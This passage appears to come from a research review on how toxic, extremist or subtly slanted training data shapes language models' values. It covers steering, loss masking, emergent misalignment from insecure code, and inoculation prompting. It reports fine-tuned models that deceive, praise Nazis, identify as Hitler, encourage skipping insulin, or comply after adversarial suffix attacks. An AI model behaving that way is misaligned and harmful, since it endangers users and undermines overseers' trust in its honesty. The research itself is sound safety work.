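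Steering makes a model worse at predicting text. Weak steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.03, so it typically gave the correct next token about 3% less probability. Strong steering gave the model a nearly perfect toxicity score of 2.63 but damaged it badly, raising its loss by 0.61 and cutting that probability by almost half. The fairest comparison is between models with similar losses. The 4chan model with medium steering had a loss of 2.85 and a toxicity score of 8, while the clean model with strong steering had a loss of 2.88 and a score of 20.

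Adding 4chan text reduced toxicity only up to a point. Under steering, toxicity fell until the share reached 10% and then rose, though it stayed below the clean model's. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% (26.88) and rose to 29.34 at 20%. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right share by experiment. Ten percent suited a small model trained on relatively little text, and there is no particular reason to expect the same figure in other settings.

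### Abusive language and political outlook

The experiment provides good evidence for only one of the four outcomes that can follow from exposure, which is knowledge. The models trained on more 4chan text were better at identifying whether a statement was toxic, and the probe results support the same conclusion. Toxicity also rose in the untreated models, as one would expect of base models.

Li and colleagues provide a little evidence on whether the models refuse harmful requests under attack. They used a program that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply when added to a request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% of 200 harmful requests, whether or not the model had trained on 4chan. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with 10% 4chan text. With only 200 requests, this gap could be chance, but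 the results show no sign that the 4chan text made the steered model easier to attack.

The study did not test whether the models adopted the beliefs or politics of 4chan's users. This is unfortunate because the board is a political forum as well as an abusive one. A model might learn from it both to insult a minority and to rank its members last when a landlord asks it to rank applicants. Steering the model away from toxicity could remove the insults without changing the ranking, and Perspective would still rate the output as less toxic. The model may also have learned no such preference, but only a test of its choices could show that.

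The models were also tiny by current standards, and their post-training was much simpler than what leading developers do now. The advantage of toxic pretraining ranged from under two points to more than twenty depending on the treatment, so its size under a full modern pipeline is hard to predict.

### Learning from toxic text without imitating it

Posts from 4chan differ from web pages in many ways besides toxicity, and Li and colleagues had no comparison model trained on harmless forum posts. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) included one in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They took an almost finished OLMo 1B and replaced about 5% of its last 4 billion training tokens with Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Ordinary training on these documents made the model better at recognising toxic comments and also more likely to write them. A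 model trained on only the harmless sentences from Reddit became no better at recognising toxicity, so the improvement seems to come from the toxic text itself.

Wang and colleagues also applied loss masking to the toxic words. The model still has to predict the harmless words that follow, and understanding the preceding insult helps it do that. The masked model recognised toxicity better than a model trained normally on the same documents, and its output was much less toxic. This was still true after fine-tuning on 150,000 example instructions.

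A second experiment separated knowledge from imitation even more clearly. Researchers fine-tuned a model on facts about invented authors while masking the authors' names. The model then answered 21% of questions about them fully correctly, up from 3.5% before training, and used a name in only 4% of its answers. With ordinary fine-tuning, it answered 28% fully correctly and used a name in 34% of its answers. The model therefore learned somewhat less with masking, but produced most of its answers without the unwanted names.

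This weakens the practical case for Li and colleagues' method of teaching a model to write like 4chan and then steering it back, since a developer may be able to teach the model about toxic text without teaching it to imitate that text. In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) offer another alternative, which is to estimate how much individual training tokens contribute to toxic output and suppress the worst of them during training. Toxicity fell to as little as a tenth of the level in an uncensored model, and as little as a third of the level reached with established methods such as DPO.

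### Whether clean data makes a model less safe

Work on refusals partly supports the idea that pretraining data can contain too little toxic text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. All the models then had the same safety training, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals. After this fine-tuning, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the model pretrained only on text rated 0 complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues think the second model had never learned to recognise harm. This explanation fits the results from 4chan and Reddit, but they didn't test it separately.

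Some of the same researchers found something similar in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). Under ordinary sampling, the base models trained only on safe text were the least safe. The safest were trained on safe text first, with harmful material added after 20% or 60% of training. This suggests that safe text alone is poor preparation. But the harmful material had been rewritten, labelled or paired with a refusal, so the study doesn't replicate the 4chan experiment or show that adding raw toxic text helps.

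The text a model is trained on last may matter most. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a partly trained model of about a billion parameters and further trained each of several copies on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy was trained on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. After fine-tuning, it refused harmful requests about as often as a copy trained on ordinary web pages. Both copies then went through direct preference optimization (DPO) on general preference data, which lowered the refusal rate of the web-page copy by 32 percentage points and that of the harmful-scenario copy by 24.

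The critiques protected the model only when they came at the end of pretraining, and the protection almost vanished when they were a very small fraction of the text it had already been trained on. A copy trained on general writing about values and AI governance gained little or no protection. Lu and colleagues' result concerns how long a refusal lasts, so it is evidence about the model's restraint rather than its values.

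### Rewriting toxic text

Developers can have a language model rewrite toxic text instead of keeping or deleting it. Maini and colleagues did this with moderately harmful pages. One page displayed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with little comment. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child that such killings were a painful part of the country's history. Adding text of this kind reduced compliance with harmful requests from 43.8% to 33.6%. Compliance fell to 25.1% when the researchers turned the worst pages into dialogues with refusals, and to 20.0% when they added moral lessons. These rewrites both remove harmful content and supply a point of view.

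Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, try to change as little as possible. Their system first trains a small model on hate speech. While a larger model rewrites a text, the system lowers the probability of words that the small model favours much more strongly. It produces several candidates and picks the one with the highest score:

score = λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s

Here t is the candidate's toxicity, s is its similarity in meaning to the original, and λ, which they set to 0.5, balances the two. They fine-tuned existing models on a rewritten hate speech dataset. For GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 54% to 18%. For Llama 2, with 7 billion, it fell from 59% to 16%. The output became less fluent and varied, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can lose sarcasm and emotional force.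 Because these models had already been pretrained on ordinary web text, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a model were pretrained only on rewritten text.

The formula has a more serious weakness with extremist text, because it rewards a rewrite for keeping the original meaning, and in propaganda the meaning is the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one rewrite of the pamphlet politely repeats the claim that a minority secretly controls the banks. With a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.9, it would score 0.925. An equally polite rewrite stating that the claim is false might have a similarity of only 0.6. It would score 0.775, and the first rewrite would be chosen. A model trained on the resulting corpus could still learn the same beliefs from politer text.

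*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested two ways of handling toxic or hateful sentences, which made up 3.39% of the training corpus for a set of small models. Having a language model rewrite the sentences while keeping their meaning reduced the trained models' bias surprisingly little. Deleting them reduced bias significantly and slightly lowered performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance about as much but reduced bias less, so the loss of text alone can't explain the result. Rewriting may have had little effect because the rewriting model introduced its own biases, as the researchers suggest, or because the sentences kept their meaning.

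The BabyLM result is also the clearest evidence against the idea that toxic text is generally good for models. Li and colleagues measured abusive language after treatment to suppress it, while the BabyLM study measured bias, which is closer to an outlook. Both findings could be true of the same model, because training on abusive text might make abusive language easier to suppress and still leave the model more prejudiced.

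Rewriting also fails when a model can work out the harmful part for itself. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, where a model may say that a drug causes heart failure, because patients need to know, but must not name such a drug to someone who wants to cause it. The researchers removed every statement of the second kind from pretraining. The 135-million-parameter model still gave the forbidden answer 31% of the time when they started its reply for it, and 43% after harmless fine-tuning. When they instead rewrote those statements as warnings, these rates were 43% and 62%.

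Removing all mention of bad effects stopped the forbidden answers, but accuracy on safe questions dropped from 73% to 54%. Removing extremist pamphlets might run into the same problem, because a model that knows which groups extremists blame and how recruiting leaflets generally work could probably write one without having read any.

### Models trained to recognise extremists

Some researchers train models on extremist text so that the models can detect it. HateBERT, an early example, is a version of Google's BERT that researchers trained further on comments from communities Reddit had banned, so that it would be better at detecting abusive language.

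Extremist forums pose another problem because their members write in code. On forums for incels, men who blame women for their own lack of relationships, "roping" means suicide. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from an incel forum and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. They continued training a multilingual model on about 9 million posts from each forum by having it fill in hidden words. Then they fine-tuned it to rate other texts, mostly jihadist and far-right, by how radical they were and how urgently they called for action. They also tested it on hate speech. The scores below are F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 100.

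| Test | No forum posts | Incel posts | Stormfront posts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for action, English | 64.6 | 68.1 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| Radicalisation, English | 56.4 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 60.0 |
| Call for action, French | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Radicalisation, French | 61.7 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| Hate speech against immigrants | 77.0 | 76.0 | 78.1 | 76.9 |
| Hate speech against women | 78.8 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 79.4 |

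In English, the forum posts usually improved detection by two to four points. The largest gain, 5.2 points, came when the model also learned to identify a text's ideology. Incel posts helped even though the test texts came from other movements, so the model must have learned something more general than one forum's slang. In French, the posts made almost no difference to one test and lowered scores on the other, unsurprisingly, since the forums are mostly in English. Each forum's posts improved detection of hate speech against that forum's usual target by about one point but had no effect on detection of hate speech against the other forum's target.

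A model can also learn the code from examples in its prompt, without further training. de Kock and colleagues asked Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model, to define words from the incel forum. It was right 45% of the time when given only the word, and 90% of the time when given fuller instructions and ten example posts. For Stormfront, which relies more on acronyms and symbols, it was right 74% of the time with ten posts. A moderation team that needs a glossary may therefore not have to train a model on millions of hateful posts.

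De Kock and colleagues don't report testing whether the further training changed the models' attitudes. They restrict access to the models and data to verified researchers, partly because someone could use them to generate toxic text. A model that only fills in blanks and labels text has few opportunities to act on a value, but it can still learn a forum's associations. Researchers could have it complete neutral sentences about immigrants or women before and after the training, and count how often the missing word turns hostile. They could also check whether it starts to flag harmless posts by people the forum attacks. The small gain in detecting hate speech against immigrants doesn't show whether the model became prejudiced, since it could learn to recognise Stormfront's language with or without adopting the prejudice.

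## How fine-tuning on a narrow slant spreads into a broad ideology

Most of the experiments so far changed what a model reads. Companies often fine-tune an assistant on a few hundred example replies to suit their business, and those examples may carry a point of view that nobody meant to spread. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether a mild slant on one subject carries over to others.

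The researchers had Claude write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 technical economics questions. On the best tax base, for example, Claude warned in the right-leaning answer that taxing capital discourages investment, favoured taxing the wealth concentrated at the top in the left-leaning one, and weighed efficiency against fairness in the balanced one. All the answers are in dry academic prose and mention no parties or politicians. The researchers reviewed every answer, and all the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation screening. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers.

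The other datasets had 50 to 150 examples. In one pair, the assistant preferred country music to hip-hop or the reverse. Another set contained food-safety advice written in a scientific voice, in the voice of a wellness magazine, or with pseudoscientific claims. A third contained workplace advice in the style of an HR consultant focused on diversity. Apart from the pseudoscience, the answers were factually defensible.

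### How far the slant spreads

An AI judge, also GPT-4.1, scored answers on unrelated topics from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). For each topic k, the researchers calculated a shift:

Δ(k) = mean score after fine-tuning − mean score before

Breadth is the range of topics on which this shift clearly differs from zero. For example, the original model's answers about criminal justice averaged 0.65. After training only on right-leaning economics data, they averaged about 0.33, a shift of about −0.32.

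| Topic | Right-leaning economics | Balanced economics | Left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Shopping preferences | −0.18 | −0.01 | +0.16 |
| Hobbies and practical skills (control) | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

The slanted models shifted in the expected direction on all ten political and cultural topics, and on most everyday ones. The balanced model also moved slightly right on all ten, by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.20 for the right-leaning model. About a quarter of the right-leaning model's shift may therefore come from training on academic economics, regardless of its slant.

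More ordinary data had similar effects. Fifty answers from the HR consultant produced about 90% of the shift caused by the left-leaning economics data, and 62 answers to business questions produced about three-quarters of the shift in either direction. Training on text written by people also had an effect: 147 questions and answers from conservative and libertarian think tanks moved the model right by 0.07, and 92 from left-leaning think tanks moved it left by 0.11. The slanted models solved school mathematics problems about as well as before, except for the pseudoscience model, whose score fell by 16 percentage points.

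### What fine-tuning adds to a few examples

A few examples in the context might be enough to make the original model imitate the same kind of speaker. To measure what training adds, Graham and colleagues showed the original model five training examples and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on every topic. They call the difference amplification:

amplification = shift after fine-tuning − shift after five examples

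On environmental questions, right-leaning fine-tuning shifted the model by −0.22 in this comparison, twice the −0.11 shift from the five examples. The amplification, which is the fine-tuning shift minus the shift from the examples, was therefore −0.11. On criminal justice, the five examples moved the model to the left (+0.11) while fine-tuning moved it to the right (−0.31), so the amplification was −0.42.

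Averaged over the ten topics, five left-leaning examples in the prompt produced a shift of 0.15, about three-quarters of the shift from left-leaning fine-tuning. Five right-leaning examples produced almost no shift, while right-leaning fine-tuning produced a shift of about 0.2. Graham and colleagues recommend this kind of prompting as a way to preview the effects of fine-tuning with little compute, but here it would have missed nearly all of the rightward shift. Fine-tuning also used 200 examples rather than five, so some of the amplification may come from the number of examples.

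### Extreme answers

Some answers went far beyond the training data. When asked an open question about Black people, the right-leaning economics model attributed remaining inequalities mainly to skills and preferences, not to discrimination. The model that preferred country music repeated an antisemitic claim about Jewish power when asked what it thought of Jewish people. When asked for the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning economics model argued that redistribution usually requires violence or a credible threat of it. That last answer is weaker evidence of a changed outlook because the user asked for the argument.

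The researchers also wrote 85 questions to draw out hard-right views and 85 to draw out hard-left ones. A judge scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

| Model | Hard-right test | Hard-left test |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-coded music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
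| Left-coded music | 0.28 | 0.40 |

With three answers per question, the balanced economics model did as badly on the hard-right test as the right-leaning one. In a rerun with five answers per question, the balanced model scored 0.29 and the right-leaning one 0.40, compared with 0.14 for the original model.

These tests seem to measure restraint as well as ideology. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics nearly tripled the hard-left score, and fine-tuning on left-coded music tripled the hard-right score. Weakened restraint would explain why scores rose on the side opposite the training material, which a change of political outlook wouldn't.

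The scoring rule also makes the results harder to interpret, because it gives a refusal without an explanation a score between 0.4 and 0.6. A model that had only learned to answer briefly could therefore score as more extreme. *InstructReplay* (2026) found that models become terse on unrelated requests after fine-tuning on short factual answers, and the music answers were often only a sentence or two long. But brief refusals can't fully account for the right-coded music model's score of 0.65, which is above that range.

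### Checks that don't rely on an AI judge

The breadth results rely on GPT-4.1 to judge what counts as left or right. Judges from three other model families gave very similar results, but they might share the same biases. Graham and colleagues therefore also had the models choose one answer from each of 159 pairs, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and counted their choices. The original model chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time. The figure was 86% after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics, 59% after balanced economics and 42% after right-leaning economics.

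The models also answered questionnaires written by people. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government agency's quiz that matches voters to parties, the original model's answers had a 24% match with the far-right AfD, compared with 89% for the right-coded music model. The music model's training data contained opinions about songs and artists but no politics.

The evidence for right-leaning economics is less clear. On the economic axis of the Political Compass Test, the original model scored −8.4, the right-leaning one −4.0 and the balanced one −3.5, so balanced training moved the model slightly further right than right-leaning training did. The same pattern appeared when the researchers repeated the breadth test on Gemma-3, a smaller, 12-billion-parameter open model from Google. Training on left-leaning economics shifted it by +0.09, right-leaning economics by −0.04 and balanced economics by −0.06.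 The leftward effect replicated well, but the rightward effect on Gemma could come from economics training in general.

### Earlier results with openly political data

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, found that a political slant learned on one topic spreads to others. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 partisan answers on a single topic, such as race or immigration, after removing questions that touched on the study's other topics. They scored answers from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

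Training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race moved its score on science from −0.52 to +0.35. As few as 100 answers about gender shifted Llama-2's views on the economy and race. The effect remained when 1,000 partisan answers made up only about 2% of the training set.

The effect varied between models. Fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about immigration moved GPT-3.5 well to the right on guns, but moved Llama-2 somewhat to the left, from −0.06 to −0.25. The prompt for generating answers asked for a distinct political position, although it allowed a neutral one. This probably made the models look more partisan than they would in an ordinary conversation.

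*Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2025) extended this work to five positions, from progressive left to conservative right, using sources that included real politicians' statements. Fine-tuning improved the models' ability to express these positions much more than explicit instructions did.

Graham and colleagues add that the training data need not look political. A moderator could spot partisan answers about immigration, but would have no obvious reason to reject an answer expressing a preference for Johnny Cash.

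### Hitler's biography in harmless pieces

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues published a more extreme case. They fine-tuned a model on answers that together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler but were each innocuous, so a moderator could not have told from any single one what the model was learning. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) cites Betley and colleagues as reporting that the model identified itself as Hitler and expressed extreme views.

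*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a similar result with a different model, Qwen3-14B. Researchers trained it to name a place when given a number, with answers such as "Danzig", the German name for the Polish city of Gdańsk. The data contained no nationalist text, but the model began to express German nationalism unprompted and talk about the imperial and Nazi eras.

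The coherence study's researchers trained their own version of the Hitler model and found its new identity much less consistent than this suggests. When a user asked "Who are you?", it often replied that it was the chancellor of Germany or something similar. But it was equally likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who *am I*?" The researchers concluded that the model brought up Hitler and Nazism in almost any context rather than adopting a coherent persona.

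### Inferring the speaker

The usual explanation for all these results is the one Marks and colleagues give for the Assistant, that training shifts it towards the sort of speaker who would give such answers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows how weak clues could add up:

P(speaker | answers) ∝ P(speaker) × P(answer 1 | speaker) × P(answer 2 | speaker) × …

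Suppose, with invented numbers, that one speaker in 1,000 is a committed ideologue, and that an ideologue is twice as likely as anyone else to give each training answer. Each answer then doubles the odds that the speaker is an ideologue. Those odds are still only about 1 to 500 after one answer, but they are about even after ten and about 1,000 to one after 20, though no single answer has to be extreme. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning carries out this calculation, but it explains how 200 mild answers, or a biography split into harmless pieces, could point to one sort of person.

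The music results fit this explanation well, since a taste for country music and opinions about criminal justice are connected mainly by the kind of person stereotyped as having both. Graham and colleagues asked six models from different companies to label the music answers and the forced-choice options as left or right without seeing the intended labels. The models' labels matched the researchers' 92% of the time, so the stereotype is evidently widespread in training data.

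Two of the food-safety models were fine-tuned on accurate information, one in a scientific voice and the other in the voice of a wellness magazine. The researchers then tested the models on users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and scored how firmly each model pushed back. The original model scored 0.74, the scientific one 0.82 and the wellness one 0.58. The wellness model had learned no false facts about food, but it seems to have picked up some of the gullibility that often goes with its new voice.

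Other results suggest that simpler associations explain part of the effect. The right-leaning economics model also became more likely to choose the right-hand direction over the left, and starboard over port, though a conservative economist would have no obvious reason to prefer either. Graham and colleagues suspect a shallow association between words, and say that the cause of the wider effect remains unknown. The Hitler model's confusion about who it was talking to also looks more like a theme spreading indiscriminately than a model playing a role.

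Work on non-political traits makes the role-based explanation more plausible. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to be sycophantic or to make things up in one domain did the same in domains such as health and car maintenance. A later section discusses the best-known case, a model that became broadly malicious after learning to write insecure code.

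Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that a simple formula often predicts how far such a trait spreads:

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend mainly on the pair of domains. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions would give it on about 31% of home-repair questions. A model that gave it on 84% of medical questions would give it on about 54% of home-repair questions.

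Changing the learning rate or the length of training reduced the spread mainly by weakening the slant itself, which doesn't help a developer who wants a strong slant on one subject and none elsewhere. Training only the last three layers of the network did reduce the spread of unsafe advice, but not of sycophancy. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test political slants.

### When the assistant is the speaker

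The think-tank experiment illustrates the difference between reading a document and learning to give a reply. GPT-4.1 had probably read many similar think-tank pages during pretraining, which helped it predict what think tanks write. When Graham and colleagues turned 147 such pages into assistant replies and fine-tuned the model on them, its answers on other topics moved to the political right.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically by training models in habits such as sycophancy and mentioning goblins, each time under one of 15 instructions about which character to play. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread to other characters, while one learned under a more unusual character tended to stay with that character. The researchers used the models' internal activity to measure how far each training character was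 from the default assistant. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits stayed more confined to the training character when that distance was greater, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other.

They also tested the explanation by intervening. Sycophancy learned under an instruction to adopt a "playful" character was 26 percentage points more common under that instruction than under others. When they trained the playful character to answer like the default assistant before teaching it sycophancy, the gap fell to about six points.

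This helps explain why Graham and colleagues saw such broad effects. Their training examples contained only a question and an answer, with no instruction to play a character, so the fine-tuning trained the default assistant directly. A company could perhaps limit the spread by instructing the model to play a distinctive character in the examples with slanted answers.

An assistant's learned behavior can also change more easily than its knowledge. In the *InstructReplay* experiments, training on short answers disrupted how models followed instructions and laid out their reasoning, but had much less effect on knowledge measured by tests that didn't require a written answer.

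The distinction isn't absolute, because Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about animals changed an assistant's answers more than their example replies did, though that comparison was uneven. A fair comparison would train one copy of a model on the economics answers as its own replies, and another on the same text presented as articles by a named economist. If the speaker matters as much as the other results suggest, the first copy's answers should shift much more on topics such as criminal justice.

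### Whether narrow datasets exaggerate the effect

Results from fine-tuning on 200 answers about tax may not apply to ordinary assistants, which aren't trained so narrowly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrowly trained models and found signs of the training subject even when the models read unrelated text. When the researchers amplified these traces in a model trained on risky financial advice, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by promoting high-growth stocks.

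Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which the model learns something true of every training example and applies it everywhere. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces but sometimes made the intended lesson harder to learn. They warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

Graham and colleagues tried to dilute the slant by adding one neutral example for every slanted one. The right-leaning model's average shift shrank from −0.20 to −0.02 and remained statistically clear on only two of the ten topics. The left-leaning model kept half of its shift, at +0.10, which remained statistically clear on all ten. GPT-4.1 already leaned left, which may be why the leftward slant was harder to dilute.

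Making half the data neutral also dilutes the slant only mildly. In the post-training of a major model, a few hundred slanted answers would be mixed with hundreds of thousands or millions of others. The 2% result from Chen and colleagues suggests that even a small share can matter, but those answers were openly partisan. The shifts from undiluted economics data are therefore not a reliable estimate of what mildly slanted text does in ordinary training.

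The objection is much weaker for companies that fine-tune an existing model, because they often do use small datasets on one subject. The HR and business datasets imitate this practice.

### How close this comes to value adoption

The slanted models clearly meet the first two conditions of the working standard for value adoption. They answered with no training examples in their context, so the change was in their weights, and it spread to many subjects the data didn't cover.

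The narrowly trained models do worse on consistency. In the forced-choice test, swapping the order of the two answers changed the right-leaning economics model's usual choice on 40% of items, compared with 18% for the original model. In their coherence study, Graham and colleagues asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each and had a judge group the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means perfect consistency. The narrowly trained models, including the economics ones, contradicted themselves more, which makes it hard to say that they hold the values they express.

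There is little evidence about the models' choices, because most of the tests asked for opinions. The pseudoscience model comes closest to acting on its new outlook. Its score for pushing back against dangerous delusions fell to 0.10, and it encouraged a user with type 1 diabetes who was skipping insulin. But its training data contained false health claims, and it had become worse at mathematics. None of the political models was tested on decisions about people, such as ranking rental applicants for a landlord.

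In the coherence study, mixing neutral data into the economics datasets restored the models' consistency to the level of the original GPT-4.1. In the ideology study, the left-leaning model kept half of its shift when trained on the same kind of mixture. A model that consistently expresses a smaller slant is a better candidate for value adoption than one that gives extreme answers and then contradicts them, and its slant would also be harder to notice.

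## Whether a stated purpose or a warning label changes what is learned

The economics answers and the pieces of Hitler's biography came with no explanation of why the assistant was giving them. If training shifts a model towards the sort of speaker who would give such answers, an explanation ought to matter. A lecturer who writes vulnerable code for a security class is a different sort of person from a contractor who slips the same code into a client's website. Researchers can therefore test the idea of instrumental exposure directly, by keeping the harmful text the same and changing only the stated reason for it.

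### Insecure code with and without a reason

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on coding tasks in which the assistant gave users code with security holes they hadn't asked for and didn't mention the holes. The resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general malice "emergent misalignment".

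The standard test for emergent misalignment uses eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and another model judges the answers. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled the coding tasks. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

One control dataset paired the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a course on secure coding. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned. Exposure to vulnerable code can't explain the difference, because the models trained on the second dataset also learned to write that code.

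Betley and colleagues' explanation was that a request for teaching material accounts for the insecure code without assuming bad intentions. The Bayesian reasoning that may explain the economics results also fits here. As a made-up example, a malicious assistant might plant a security hole in half of its programs, and a benign one might accidentally leave a hole in one program in 100. Each insecure program would then multiply the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the user asks for the hole, both assistants would nearly always supply it, so the insecure program would barely change those odds.

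Later work supports the main result, though not for every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that deception changed most, rising by 23 percentage points, compared with 13 on a general test of alignment. The paper suggests that writing insecure code without disclosing it may be closer to deception than to general malice, which fits the finding that the teaching version was harmless. It also cites a study that found no effect in Qwen3-32B, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found an effect in all four models it tested, including two larger Qwen models.

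### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

In October 2025, two teams independently turned the teaching result into a general technique called inoculation prompting. Developers leave the bad answers in the training data but add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then use the trained model without that instruction.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this on a harmless case. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals.

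They then placed the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure-code examples. When tested without the instruction, the resulting model gave far fewer misaligned answers than one trained without it. Inoculation had therefore reduced the broader misalignment, but the model still wrote insecure code. The same instruction also reduced misalignment from a dataset of eccentric tastes, in which the assistant named out-of-tune recorder solos as its favourite music. Those answers aren't malicious, but training on them had produced some misalignment, much as training on the country-music answers had produced political extremism.

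*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models of 6.9 billion parameters. Dubiński and colleagues also report that Anthropic's researchers saw reductions of 75 to 90% in realistic reinforcement learning, and that the company has started using the technique to train Claude.

The experiment closest to extremist material comes from Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned a small model on 24,000 persuasive, toxic replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. To inoculate the model, they added requests such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post". Four of the five requests made the model's later replies less abusive than those of a model trained normally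 and given a safety instruction only during testing. Strongly worded requests worked better than milder ones. A request for a reply that would trigger a moderation system didn't work.

As in the 4chan experiment, a classifier's score for abuse doesn't show whether the model picked up the opinions in the replies.

### Why a request might work

Tan and colleagues think the request makes the bad behaviour less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. A simplified case shows how. Suppose a model either shows a trait or doesn't, and currently shows it with probability p. An example that contains the trait has a loss of −log p, and the usual training rule pushes the log-odds of the trait upwards in proportion to

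1 − p

If a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time, training it on a Spanish answer pushes it toward Spanish with a strength of 0.99, which is one minus the probability of that answer. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 95%, the push is only 0.05, and the model's general habits change much less.

Several results support this account. A placebo prompt that closely resembled a working one, but didn't mention errors in the code, failed to prevent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training also tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where the measurement worked. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The sentence "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, so a prompt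 can request a behaviour indirectly, through what the model has already learned about a character. A similar test with Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

In the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of Wichers's project offers the related explanation that the request makes the model behave *worse* than the training examples, so the examples no longer strengthen its bad character. That would explain why the harshest requests worked best on the Reddit data.

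Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that fixed, arbitrary prompts with no relevant meaning can also stop a trait from spreading. The model may learn to show the trait only when the prompt is present. This can't be the whole explanation, because prompts requesting the trait worked better than placebo prompts in two of the studies above. But part of the benefit may have nothing to do with a stated purpose, and the model may still show the trait when given the right prompt.

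The wording also matters more than a theory about purposes would predict. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated a model against agreeing with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. Mallen, one of the paper's authors, notes that a general request is enough in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers, but that requests had to describe the exact fault in their experiments, where the model learned from ready-made answers.

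### Where the behaviour comes back

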